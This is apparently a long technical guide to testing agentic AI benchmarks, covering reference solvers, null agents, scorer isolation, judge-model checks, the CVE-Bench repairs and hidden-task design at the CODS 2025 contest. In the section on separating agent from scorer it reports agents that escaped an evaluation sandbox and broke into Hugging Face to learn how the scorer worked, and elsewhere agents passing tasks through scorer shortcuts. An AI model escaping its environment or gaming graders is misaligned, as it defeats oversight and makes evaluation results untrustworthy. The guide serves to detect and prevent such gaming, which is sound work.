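| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results | Technical staff at AI developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | None is compulsory, since adoption is voluntary | No score or pass mark |

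## Testing the tasks and the scorer before release

Checklist items such as "each task is solvable" or "the agent cannot reach the answers" describe how a benchmark behaves, so a builder can usually test them by running something. The seven tests below cover most of ABC's task and outcome items. The first two need no AI model and could have exposed several of the faults researchers found in published benchmarks in 2025.

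### Run a reference solver

The builder runs the reference solver, which may be just a set of stored solutions, through the harness as if it were an agent. It should pass every task. If it fails one, either the environment makes the task impossible or the scorer rejects correct work.

The solver is easy to run but may be hard to write. SWE-bench Verified takes its solutions from the same software projects as its tasks, and MLE-bench takes them from past contests on the competition site Kaggle. For web browsing or desktop work, someone has to script each solution. Six of the ten benchmarks in the ABC assessment got the point for a reference solver, and BIRD, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld did not. Zhu and colleagues scored this generously, giving some benchmarks the point because solutions existed. Cybench is the only benchmark for which they describe a solver that automatically completes every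 task.

The solver is also useful after release. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench 2, including one to a task whose reference solution broke when a public protein database changed how it returned certain entries. Rerunning the solver on a schedule catches this kind of change, and would probably have caught the OSWorld browser tasks that stopped working when websites were redesigned.

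The main weakness of this test is that the person who writes the solution usually knows what the scorer checks. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent must set up an old version of Windows in an emulator so that another program can send it keystrokes. The prompt doesn't specify where the control connection should be, but the scorer tries only one location. The reference solution passes because it uses that location, but an agent that makes another reasonable choice fails.

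BIRD has a similar problem with a question about the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, but the scorer accepts only the result that matches its reference query. A second person who solves each task from the prompt alone has a good chance of finding such faults, but this means doing every task twice.

### Run null agents

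Null agents test whether the scorer fails worthless work. They take minutes to write, and running one costs almost nothing unless the scorer is a judge model billed per call.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, the null agent passed 38% and the GPT-4o agent about 35%. (Conference slides by Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the 35% to a different OpenAI model, o3-mini-high.) Imagine 100 tasks in the same proportions, with 38 impossible requests that the agent should refuse and 62 that it can carry out. An agent that passes 35 tasks could have got them in very different ways:

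- It carried out 35 of the 62 possible requests and wrongly changed the database on all 38 impossible ones. Its success rate on possible requests is 56%.
- It left the database alone on 35 of the impossible requests and carried out none of the possible ones. Its success rate on possible requests is 0%.

The score of 35% is compatible with both cases and with everything in between. The agent must have failed at least 3 of the 38 impossible tasks, because it passed only 35 tasks in total. The score doesn't show that the agent is less capable than the null agent, which does nothing and would fail all 62 possible tasks.

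Reports should therefore give the null agent's score beside the score of the agent being tested. A reader who sees only "35%" will assume that the agent handled about a third of the customers properly. If the report also shows that a null agent scores 38%, the reader can tell that the 35% is little evidence of how many customers the agent handled properly, and can ask for separate results on the two kinds of task.

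Rescaling the score so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1 assumes that a real agent passes every task the null agent passes, but this agent failed some of them. With score s and floor f, the formula is (s − f) / (1 − f), which gives (0.35 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about −5%, and a success rate can't be negative.

Floors also vary within a benchmark. The same null agent passed only 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks, so a score of 50% means much more there than on the airline tasks. Requiring an agent to succeed on all of several attempts does not lower the floor, because a program that does nothing gets the same result every time. Real agents tend to score lower as the number of attempts grows, but the null agent stays at 38% on the airline tasks.

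Testing with only one null agent isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues also tried a program that replies with the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks require only that certain text appear somewhere in the reply. The research group Epoch AI reports that about 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and that the agent has to declare them infeasible. A program that declares every task infeasible should therefore pass these tasks, even though a program that does nothing should fail them.

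Null agents reveal only shortcuts that take no skill, so a null agent's score of zero does not rule out shortcuts that a capable agent could find.

### Separate the agent from the scorer, and reset the environment

To test the separation between the agent and the scorer, the builder works inside the agent's environment, with the agent's permissions and network access, and tries to read the reference answers, alter the tests and contact the scorer. Every attempt should fail. The harness can also compare the scorer's files before and after each run and void the run if they have changed.

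This test guards against the largest errors, because a gap in isolation can affect every task, as it did in SWE-Lancer, while a mistake in one task's answer affects only that task. The test needs an engineer with some knowledge of security, and fixing a gap may mean rebuilding the harness so that the scorer runs in a separate container. The test covers only the gaps that the engineer thinks to look for.

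Broken tasks add to the danger because an agent that cannot succeed honestly may look for another way to pass. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

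Resetting the environment needs its own test. The builder can run the reference solver on all the tasks in two orders and check that the verdicts match. A harsher test first runs a program that deletes or changes whatever it can, then runs the reference solver on the next task. Of the ten benchmarks, only BIRD lost the point for clean-up. Its harness neither made the database read-only nor restored it between runs, so an agent's stray edit could change the right answers for later tasks.

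These reruns use extra computing time, and they can miss faults that appear only occasionally. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark discussed below, sometimes gave different results depending on whether the web application or the evaluator finished starting up first, and two runs might well agree by chance.

### Vary the test inputs

A scorer that runs an agent's code tests it only on the chosen inputs. The builder can therefore run passing solutions on new inputs to see which ones fail.

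One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a Python charting library. The agent has to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two columns of data, x and y. In the test data, both values are missing from the same rows. One agent's solution deleted the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test but would fail if only one x value were missing.

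Zhu and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues, who strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that agents could pass about 5% of its tasks without a correct solution. These false passes changed the average score by only about 2%, but they affected 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. Competing agents often have nearly equal scores, so a few wrongly graded solutions can reorder them.

This takes a lot of work on a larger scale. To reach their estimate that KernelBench's success rate was 31 points too high, Zhu and colleagues first sampled three agent-written programs for each task in the benchmark's first level. They asked a language model, o3-mini, to look for flaws and write a test for each one. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large existing collection of agent-written programs. The manual check matters because a bad new test would reject correct programs,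 replacing false passes with false failures.

No set of test inputs covers every case. Builders can measure which lines of code the tests run and find the ones they miss, but a line that ran once on an easy input may still be wrong.

### Compare a judge model with people

If the scorer is a judge model, experts should label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. AssetOpsBench did this with four experts and 40 tasks.

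The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor summary. Suppose the experts fail 80% of the runs. A judge that fails everything will agree with them 80% of the time, although it has no ability to tell good runs from bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and would be 0. Two separate error rates are more useful still. Let a be the share of bad runs that the judge passes, b the share of good runs that it fails, and p the agent's true success rate. The measured score is then:

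p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a judge passes 10% of failed attempts (a) and fails 5% of successful ones (b), an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will score 27%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will score 78%. The weaker agent's score is 7 points too high and the stronger agent's is 2 points too low, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 51. A single agreement figure would not reveal these differences in scoring error.

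Checking a judge against experts mostly takes expert time, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often they agree. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of 40 runs, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The sample also has to include unusual runs. WebArena's judge accepted empty replies on tasks where the expected answer was "N/A", and a sample of ordinary, fluent answers would never have shown this. Testing how a judge handles text written to influence it requires a separate set of deliberate attacks, because agreement on runs without such text doesn't measure this.

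### Inspect surprising pilot results: the CVE-Bench revision

Builders normally test a few agents before release, so looking for odd results, such as a weak agent that keeps passing a hard task, takes little extra work.

CVE-Bench gives agents isolated copies of real web applications with known security flaws and checks whether the agent achieves one of eight kinds of attack. Its builders reviewed it with ABC after it had earned a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes what they found.

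In pilot runs, an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept succeeding at a complex task. The agent was supposed to make the web application send a request to a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether the server had received a request, so the agent passed by contacting the server directly. The builders changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10 percentage points.

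The builders linked a larger fault to the checklist item on trivial state changes. Some tasks require the agent to extract information from a database by timing the database's responses. The scorer searched the log for a delay command, but the command could appear there without running, so an agent could pass without extracting anything. The fault affected nine tasks. In version 2.0 the agent has to produce data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 points.

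Both repairs replaced a check for a sign that usually accompanies a successful attack with a check for a result that is hard to get without one. The builders also made smaller repairs. They fixed two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and another that let agents open an administrator's page without a password. The secret values that agents must find are now generated at run time, so a model cannot have memorised them in training.

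This is good evidence that an award-winning benchmark can contain serious scoring faults and that a systematic review can find them. It is weaker evidence for ABC itself, because Zhu and Kang also led the work on ABC and had insider knowledge of CVE-Bench. Outsiders using the same checklist might have found fewer faults. The drops of 10 and 32.5 points are also the largest, so the typical agent lost less.

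### What the 2025 assessment found

When Zhu and colleagues applied ABC to ten popular benchmarks in 2025, seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. A benchmark failed a part of the checklist if it missed even one item, so these counts don't measure how serious the faults were. MLE-bench failed on task validity because its prompt did not give the versions of Python and other tools, while τ-bench passed that part despite its null-agent problem.

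The individual marks show which of the tests in this section the benchmarks had covered:

| Benchmark | Reference solver | Clean reset | Answers isolated from agent | Trivial agent's score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLE-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| τ-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GAIA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
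| OSWorld | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebArena | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| KernelBench | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SWE-Lancer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BIRD | No | No | Yes | No |

The null agent is among the cheapest of these tests, and it is the one that builders most often left out of their reports.

Success rates were 31 points too high on KernelBench and 1.4 to 5.2% too high on WebArena, but 28 points too low in OSWorld's browser section. The OSWorld figure is best treated as an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the section's 46, so the leading open-source agent would have lost 28 points only if it could have passed all of them. Because the errors run in both directions, a reader can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

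These findings describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and several have changed. XLANG Lab, which built OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release in April 2024. It still collected about 300 reported issues and released a major repair in July 2025. After that, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page still warned that eight tasks involving Google Drive could fail during set-up. Epoch AI cautions that continual changes to the instructions make OSWorld scores from different dates hard to compare, so repairs have a drawback too. XLANG Lab has since built OSWorld 2.0, a separate, harder benchmark. Epoch AI describes it as 108 long tasks, each with many weighted checkpoints instead of a single pass-or-fail check.

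OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its internal evaluations and pointed to two of the benchmark's tasks as examples of unreliable grading. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds telecoms support tasks.

### Automated auditing

XLANG Lab's experience suggests that careful people miss many faults, and repeatedly reviewing hundreds of tasks by hand takes a lot of work. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built an AI agent to do part of this review. It collects a task's instructions, environment files, tests and reference answer, and looks for conflicts between them. It mainly judges whether most of a group of five competent developers, given only the prompt, would produce something the tests accept. The agent labels a fault "major" if the prompt leaves out or obscures something that expertise can't supply, and "minor" if a developer could work out what's needed with some effort.

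In static mode, the auditor reads only the task materials. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' runs and the test output, which can expose faults that appear only during a run, such as a change in an outside service.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported static audits of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, most of them not agentic. The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of all the tasks, 20.6% of those in agent and tool-use benchmarks, and 14.1% of those in coding benchmarks.

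Some of these findings are wrong. Human reviewers checked samples, and counted a finding as fully correct or as partly correct if it was close to a real fault:

| Mode and sample | Findings checked | Fully correct | Fully or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, major faults from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Static, minor faults from the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| With run records, major faults from SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

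Run records probably help, but the table doesn't prove it. The samples are small and come from different benchmarks, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 60 to 83% for the static major faults and 75 to 98% for those found with run records.

To measure how many faults the auditor missed, which those percentages don't show, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made independently. They extracted 21 separate faults from the maintainers' changes. With run records, the auditor had fully identified 14 of them and partly identified another 3. It also reported faults in tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Reviewers checked 11 of those findings and judged 8 fully correct.

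On average, static mode gave a "major" label to only about half of the major faults that trajectory mode found. However, a builder can use static mode before any agent has run. It costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks, which is far less than the cost of 400 hours of skilled work.

The auditor's reports also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain in the repaired benchmarks. In static mode, it reported major faults in 60 of the 369 tasks in the repaired version of OSWorld. If 73% of those reports are correct, about 44 tasks, or 12% of the benchmark, still have a serious problem. It found no major faults in the 114 telecoms tasks of τ²-bench.

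When Wang and colleagues removed every flagged task, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three entries on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but some others moved by up to eight. Removing any set of hard tasks would raise scores, so the rise does not prove that the removed tasks were broken. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the auditor, which reads run records, was simply flagging whatever the agents failed, and found that it also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed.

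The auditor mainly checks whether competent people would fail a task unfairly, so it is better suited to finding false failures than false passes. It entirely missed four faults in Terminal-Bench 2, one of which was a set of leftover files that made cheating possible. A builder who uses an automated audit therefore still needs to run null agents and test the isolation separately.

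## Keeping test tasks hidden

A benchmark can pass every pre-release test and still give misleading scores once teams start competing on it, because some of the changes that raise a team's score help only on the particular tasks in the test. Researchers call this overfitting. Organisers guard against it with hidden tasks, which leaves them six things to decide. The CODS 2025 organisers decided as follows:

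| Choice | What the CODS organisers did |
|---|---|
| What to withhold | The wording and answers of all tasks, and all scores on the final set until the end |
| How new the hidden tasks should be | Close variations on the development tasks |
| How many to use | 11 |
| How often to replace them | Once, between the development phase and the final evaluation |
| Who holds them | The organisers |
| How much weight they get | Half as much as the public score |

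### What to withhold

Contests on Kaggle usually publish the test inputs and withhold only the answers. This works badly for agent benchmarks because their test sets are often small. With 11 visible tasks, a team could work out each answer by hand and write it into the agent's prompt. Withholding the tasks as well prevents this, but then the organisers have to run every agent themselves, and teams have to package their code in the exact format required.

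Scores also reveal information about hidden tasks. After each development run, a CODS team could see 66 pass-or-fail marks, covering 11 numbered tasks on six criteria. Because the numbering stayed the same between runs, a team could change its agent, resubmit and see which tasks had improved, without knowing what any of the tasks were. Patel and colleagues offered this detail to help teams debug their agents. It probably helped, but it also gave teams much more to overfit to than a single percentage would have.

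A limit on submissions reduces the risk. CODS allowed each team 50 attempts, but Codabench tracked accounts rather than teams, and 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one account. A limit per team works only if the organisers link each team's accounts. Most ranked teams reached their best score within five finished submissions, so few seem to have gained much from many small adjustments.

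Organisers can also prohibit exploiting feedback. AMPLIFAI's *Eligibility and registration*, the terms of a medical-imaging challenge, forbids competitors to infer the protected data or extract sensitive information through repeated submissions. Such a rule is hard to enforce because trying to extract information looks much like debugging.

### How repeated feedback inflates a score

Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits sets of random guesses, each of which usually scores within a point or two of 50%. The competitor reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that all the sets lean slightly towards the right answers, and then takes a majority vote across them. After 500 submissions, this vote would score about 71% on the public leaderboard but still score 50% on new questions.

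Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015) and proposed a leaderboard that resists it. Let s be the raw score of a new submission, R the best score that the leaderboard has shown the team so far, and η a fixed step size. The rule is:

- If s > R + η, show s, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, show R again.

A team whose score rises by less than η sees no change, so it cannot collect many small, lucky gains and combine them. Blum and Hardt proved that, with n test examples and k submissions, the error in the best score shown is at most of the order of:

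(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so it matters much less than the number of test examples. Ignoring a constant factor, 50 submissions and 10,000 examples give a value of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 11 tasks, the value is 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing, so a better leaderboard rule could not have made up for the small size of the CODS test.

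On large test sets, overfitting through feedback seems to be a smaller problem in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores across more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The exceptions tended to have small test sets or splits that were not random. Kaggle test sets often have thousands of examples, which the organisers typically split at random into a public and a private part. CODS had 11 tasks per phase and matched them by hand, so the Kaggle result is only weak evidence that overfitting was a small problem there.

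### Public and hidden scores at CODS

Patel and colleagues report these results for each team's best public submission in each track:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Change in the mean | −11.30 | −1.40 |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

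A rank correlation of 1 means both sets of scores rank the teams in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Teams with high public scores in planning tended to get high hidden scores too, but Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores in execution "carry no signal about hidden performance".

That conclusion is too strong for 13 teams. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation ρ is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is −0.131 and the standard error is 0.316. The 95% interval for z is therefore −0.131 ± 0.620, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.64 and 0.45. (The interval is approximate, especially since so many teams had tied scores.)

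The data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.45, which would make the public score a moderately useful guide to the hidden one, and with one of −0.64, which would mean that teams would have done better to aim for low public scores. With 13 teams, an observed correlation is statistically significant only if it is beyond about ±0.55, and an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.45 would require about 36 teams. The result shows that nobody should assume the public execution ranking was informative, but it doesn't show that the ranking was uninformative.

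It is also unclear how many teams the figures cover. An appendix to the retrospective gives the planning correlation as 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04, which fits the 11 teams in the final ranking and not the 20 planning entries. The p-value of 0.71 for execution also fits 11 teams better than 13, for which it should be about 0.67. With 11 teams, the interval for execution widens to between −0.68 and 0.51. For planning, a correlation of 0.69 with 20 entries gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.87, while 0.62 with 11 teams gives 0.03 to 0.89. The planning correlation is probably positive either way, but its strength is very uncertain.

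### Tasks that almost nobody solved

The retrospective also reports how often agents completed each task, from about 244 runs per development task and 35 per hidden task. These figures combine the two tracks. The table puts each development task beside its hidden counterpart, with a measure of how similar their wording is:

| Development task / hidden task | Development runs that succeeded | Hidden runs that succeeded | Similarity |
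|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata for Chiller 6 / Chiller 3 | 81% | 86% | 0.80 |
| One week of data from one sensor / from all sensors | 23% | 74% | 0.87 |
| Failures detectable from available sensors / temperature sensors | 45% | 66% | 0.91 |
| Failures detectable from supply temperature / temperature and power sensors | 71% | 77% | 0.96 |
| Are forecasting models supported? / What types of analysis are supported? | 79% | 0% | 0.62 |
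| Is TTM supported? / Is LSTM supported? | 81% | 74% | 0.56 |
| All work orders for one machine in 2017 / corrective ones only | 1% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Summary of events in June 2020 / in its first week | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Bundling corrective work orders, 2017–2019 / 2017 only | 0% | 0% | 0.76 |
| End-to-end: failures detectable from chiller efficiency / temperature sensors | 55% | 66% | 0.94 |
| End-to-end: failures detectable from available sensors / temperature and power sensors | 40% | 74% | 0.88 |

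Of the 11 development tasks, three were on work orders that runs almost never solved. No run solved two of them, and only about 2 of 243 runs solved the third. Teams could realistically score on only the other eight, and the highest public score in either track was 8/11, or 72.73%. No run solved four of the 11 hidden tasks, including one on which agents scored zero on every measure, so the highest possible hidden score was 7/11, or 63.64%.

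Patel and colleagues call the planning leaderboard saturated because several teams tied at the top, and they recommend adding tasks or giving partial credit. The top teams at CODS had solved everything except tasks that almost no agent solved, whereas saturation usually means that a test has become too easy. More tasks of the same kinds would separate the teams better, but agents would still get no credit for work orders. Partial credit might help with that, provided the work-order tasks are sound.

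The agents at CODS may simply have lacked the ability to complete the tasks. In the original AssetOpsBench experiments, Patel and colleagues found that a Llama model of the same size completed only 7 of 36 work-order tasks. But when hundreds of runs fail a task, organisers should check that a reference solver can pass it before counting it in a ranking.

The two ceilings also distort comparisons between teams. An agent that solved every solvable task in both phases would fall from 72.73 to 63.64, a drop of 9.09 points, without any overfitting. One planning entry had exactly these scores. Patel and colleagues interpret its drop, the smallest among the entries with the top public score, as a sign that the worked examples in its prompt generalised well. Three other entries fell from 72.73 to 54.55, and the retrospective attributes such drops to strategies that overfit. Each of the three solved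 only one task fewer than the planning entry, on a single run. The organisers treated one of them as equivalent to the starter template, though without access to its source code. If they were right, its author had hardly tuned it to the public tasks.

(Another planning entry has a public score of 71.43. This is 5/7 as a percentage, and no number of passes out of 11 gives it.)

### What happens when organisers pick each team's best run

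The average development run completed 43% of its tasks, but the planning entries that advanced to the hidden phase had an average public score of 54%. The gap is partly because teams improved their agents and the organisers skipped the weak early versions, but a team's best run is also likely to be one of its luckiest.

The success rates in the table give a rough idea of how much luck could matter. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i and the tasks succeed or fail independently, the variance of the number of tasks solved is:

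Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≈ 1.60

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, which is 1.26 tasks, or about 11.5 points. A team that ran the same agent three times and kept the best result would expect a score about 10 points above the agent's true average, or 13 points above with five runs. The success rates mix many different agents, so one agent's score probably varies somewhat less than this. Still, the 234 finished submissions average about seven for each of the 33 entries, which gives teams many chances to get a lucky score.

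Luck on the public tasks does not carry over to a new run on new tasks, so the average hidden score would be lower than the average public score even if no team had overfitted. The hidden set also contained the extra unsolvable task. Agents completed its development counterpart 79% of the time and the hidden version 0% of the time, which alone took about 7 points off the average score. These two effects are large enough to account for the whole 11.30-point drop in planning.

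The execution track complicates this explanation. The organisers used the same tasks and the same selection rule there, yet the mean fell by only 1.40 points. Planning entries may have overfitted more, or the difference could be chance. Under the same rough assumptions, the 9.9-point gap between the two drops has a standard error of about 5.5 points.

The retrospective itself gives two answers. In one appendix, Patel and colleagues note that agents completed 47% of the hidden tasks and 43% of the development tasks, and conclude that the system did not overfit. In another, they use the drops in individual entries' scores as evidence that some strategies did. The first comparison sets the selected entries' hidden runs against all the development runs, including the weak ones, which makes overfitting look smaller than it is. The second uses public scores that selection had inflated, which makes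 it look larger. The drop from public to hidden score combines three things:

public score − hidden score = luck in selection + overfitting + difference in difficulty

Organisers could separate the effects of luck, task difficulty and overfitting on the gap between an entry's public and hidden scores. To estimate luck, they could rerun each selected entry on the development tasks and subtract the average of its reruns from its original public score. To estimate the difference in difficulty, they could run the untouched starter template several times on both sets of tasks and measure the change in its score, since nobody has tuned the template to the tasks. The rest of the gap is the estimate of overfitting.

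Rerunning all 33 entries five times would take 1,815 task runs, nearly as many as the 1,947 successful runs the organisers logged during development. Even one rerun per entry would remove the selection luck from the average, although each team's estimate would still be very noisy.

### How new the hidden tasks were

Hidden tasks can detect overfitting only if they differ meaningfully from the development tasks. An agent that has overfitted to the development tasks will also do well on near copies of them.

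The CODS pairs are close variations, although the retrospective uses the phrase "unseen asset classes". An appendix more accurately describes their purpose as testing whether agents can handle new phrasings of the same underlying task.

Patel and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The 11 pairs averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.98.

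This similarity score is a poor measure of how new a task is for an agent. The two questions in the least similar pair are whether the system supports the TTM model and whether it supports the LSTM model. An agent answers both by checking the same list, and its chances of success were about the same. The two versions of the request for one week of sensor data have a similarity of 0.87, yet success rose from 23% to 74% on the hidden version. That version may have been easier because it asks for all the sensors, so the agent doesn't have to pick the right one.

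The hidden tasks may also have been public. All 22 tasks have numbers from a single question bank, and the development and hidden numbers are interleaved. For example, the development set has sensor-data tasks 5 and 8, and the hidden set has 7 and 11. The end-to-end tasks are 604 and 607 in the development set and 605 and 606 in the hidden set. The organisers drew the development tasks from the public set of 141, and the numbering suggests that the hidden ones came from there too. This evidence is circumstantial, but looking up the 11 hidden numbers in the public dataset would settle the question.

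If the tasks were public, teams could have practised on them, though without knowing which ones the organisers would use. The model is unlikely to have memorised them in training, because every team had to use LLaMA-3-70B, which is older than the benchmark. The larger risk is that a team copied public tasks into its prompt as worked examples.

Patel and colleagues had written another 162 tasks that were more novel, covering other equipment and datasets, but have not released them. They include 17 tasks on hydraulic systems and 15 on compressor faults in metro trains. In their own experiments, agents completed only 26.7% of the metro tasks but nearly all of a set of 42 from a live maintenance system, so results on chillers are a poor guide to results on other machines. A hidden phase with the metro tasks would have tested the claim about unseen asset classes, but the organisers would have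 had to give agents new data, and a drop in scores would have been harder to interpret. Organisers who want to measure both kinds of generalisation could use two hidden sets, one with variations on the development tasks and one with new equipment, and report the results separately.

### How many tasks, how often to replace them, and how much they should count

For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error on n independent tasks is roughly 98/√n percentage points, or about 30 points for 11 tasks, 10 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. The margin is somewhat smaller when tasks vary widely in difficulty, but 11 tasks are still too few to rank teams of similar ability. The cost of writing and checking tasks limits how many most agent benchmarks can include.

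A hidden set also becomes less useful over time, since developers learn a little more about what works from each score. Automated generation could make the tasks easier to replace. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) adds electrical transformers to AssetOpsBench and describes an agent that writes new tasks for any type of equipment in the benchmark. The agent builds a profile of the equipment, generates tasks that the available tools can solve, then checks them and repairs faults. The optimised version scored 74.2 out of 100 for task quality and the baseline 73.8, a difference well within the variation between runs.

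With a quality score of 74, many generated tasks could still be faulty, so they need the same checks with a reference solver and null agents as handwritten ones. If the generator is public, competitors can also use it to produce practice material. A new set of tasks is rarely exactly as hard as the old one, so organisers who want to compare scores from different years can run a few unchanged agents on both sets to measure the difference.

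The weight of the hidden score had a large effect at CODS. The winning team, Smart Maintenance Crew, had the highest public execution score, 72.73, but fell to 45.45 on the hidden tasks. It also scored 45.45 on the hidden planning tasks. It still won, because the public score counted for twice as much as the hidden one. BlueCube, which finished fourth, scored 54.55 in planning and 63.64 in execution on the hidden tasks. On hidden scores alone, with the official 40:60 weighting of the two tracks, the results for three of the top four would have been:

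| Team | Official rank | Hidden score, both tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew | 1 | 45.5 |
| WaterLevel | 2 | 54.5 |
| BlueCube | 4 | 60.0 |

Counting public scores is reasonable because a ranking based on 22 tasks has less random error than one based on 11, and with so few hidden tasks BlueCube's lead could easily be luck. But organisers select public scores for being high, which biases them upward, especially for teams that submit more often, and averaging does not remove this bias. A better compromise would be to rerun the selected entries on the development tasks and count the new scores. This would add information without rewarding a lucky submission, but it would still reward overfitting, so the hidden tasks should count for more.

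Patel and colleagues draw a different lesson from the mismatch, recommending that future organisers use hidden evaluation from the start of the competition so that teams optimise for what the organisers want to measure. If this means showing teams their hidden scores, teams can overfit to the hidden tasks as well. Organisers could instead run every submission on the hidden tasks from the start and withhold the scores until the end. They would get hundreds of pairs of public and hidden scores instead of 33, and could see whether the gap between them widened as teams resubmitted.

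### NIST's blind-testing programme

The organisers of a competition are not always the best choice to hold its hidden tasks, because they may have built the benchmark or have an interest in the result. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, in which it holds the hidden tasks for other people's tests. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that can test models on unpublished data, which keeps the data out of models' training sets.

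People can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and publishes each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. It plans to expand the programme in four phases, from a very small number of additional tests and models to a large collection that keeps growing.

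AITE started with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* lists with the number of trials, or individual test items, in each:

| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

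In all three, a model receives text and an image and responds with text. None requires an agent to use tools or act on an environment over many steps, so AITE does not yet show how to run a blind test of agents. Assembling 10,000 working environments is much harder than assembling 10,000 images with known answers.

The programme is also very new. At launch, NIST had results for only one example model, and its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks.

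Even when the test data is hidden, developers can still overfit to it by submitting one version of a model after another and learning from the scores. With thousands of trials, though, luck affects each score much less, so developers have less noise to overfit to. The public-safety test has 3,000 trials, about 270 times as many as CODS had in its hidden phase.

Some data owners will not want to give their data even to NIST. NIST has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or obtaining a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. (CAISI is NIST's centre for AI standards.) With software of this kind, an outside evaluator could test an agent on a manufacturer's maintenance records while the records stay on the manufacturer's own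 computers. Most methods of checking that the tasks are solvable and the answers correct involve reading them, so the evaluator would need another way to check.

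## Making a score that others can recompute

Hidden tasks limit how far a team can tune its agent to the test, but the organisers still have to turn hundreds of verdicts into a ranking. For CODS, ACM IKDD advertised prizes of ₹50,000 for the winner and ₹25,000 for each of two runners-up, on a page that has no scoring formula. Anyone who doubts such a ranking should be able to recompute it from released records.

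### The records an outsider needs

| Record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The verdict on every task in every run that counts, with missing verdicts marked | Recompute each percentage and check what it is a percentage of |
| The scorer's code and version, including any judge model and its prompt | Rerun the scorer, and tell a better agent from a changed scorer |
| Each component score, with its range and direction | Check that the components are on the same scale |
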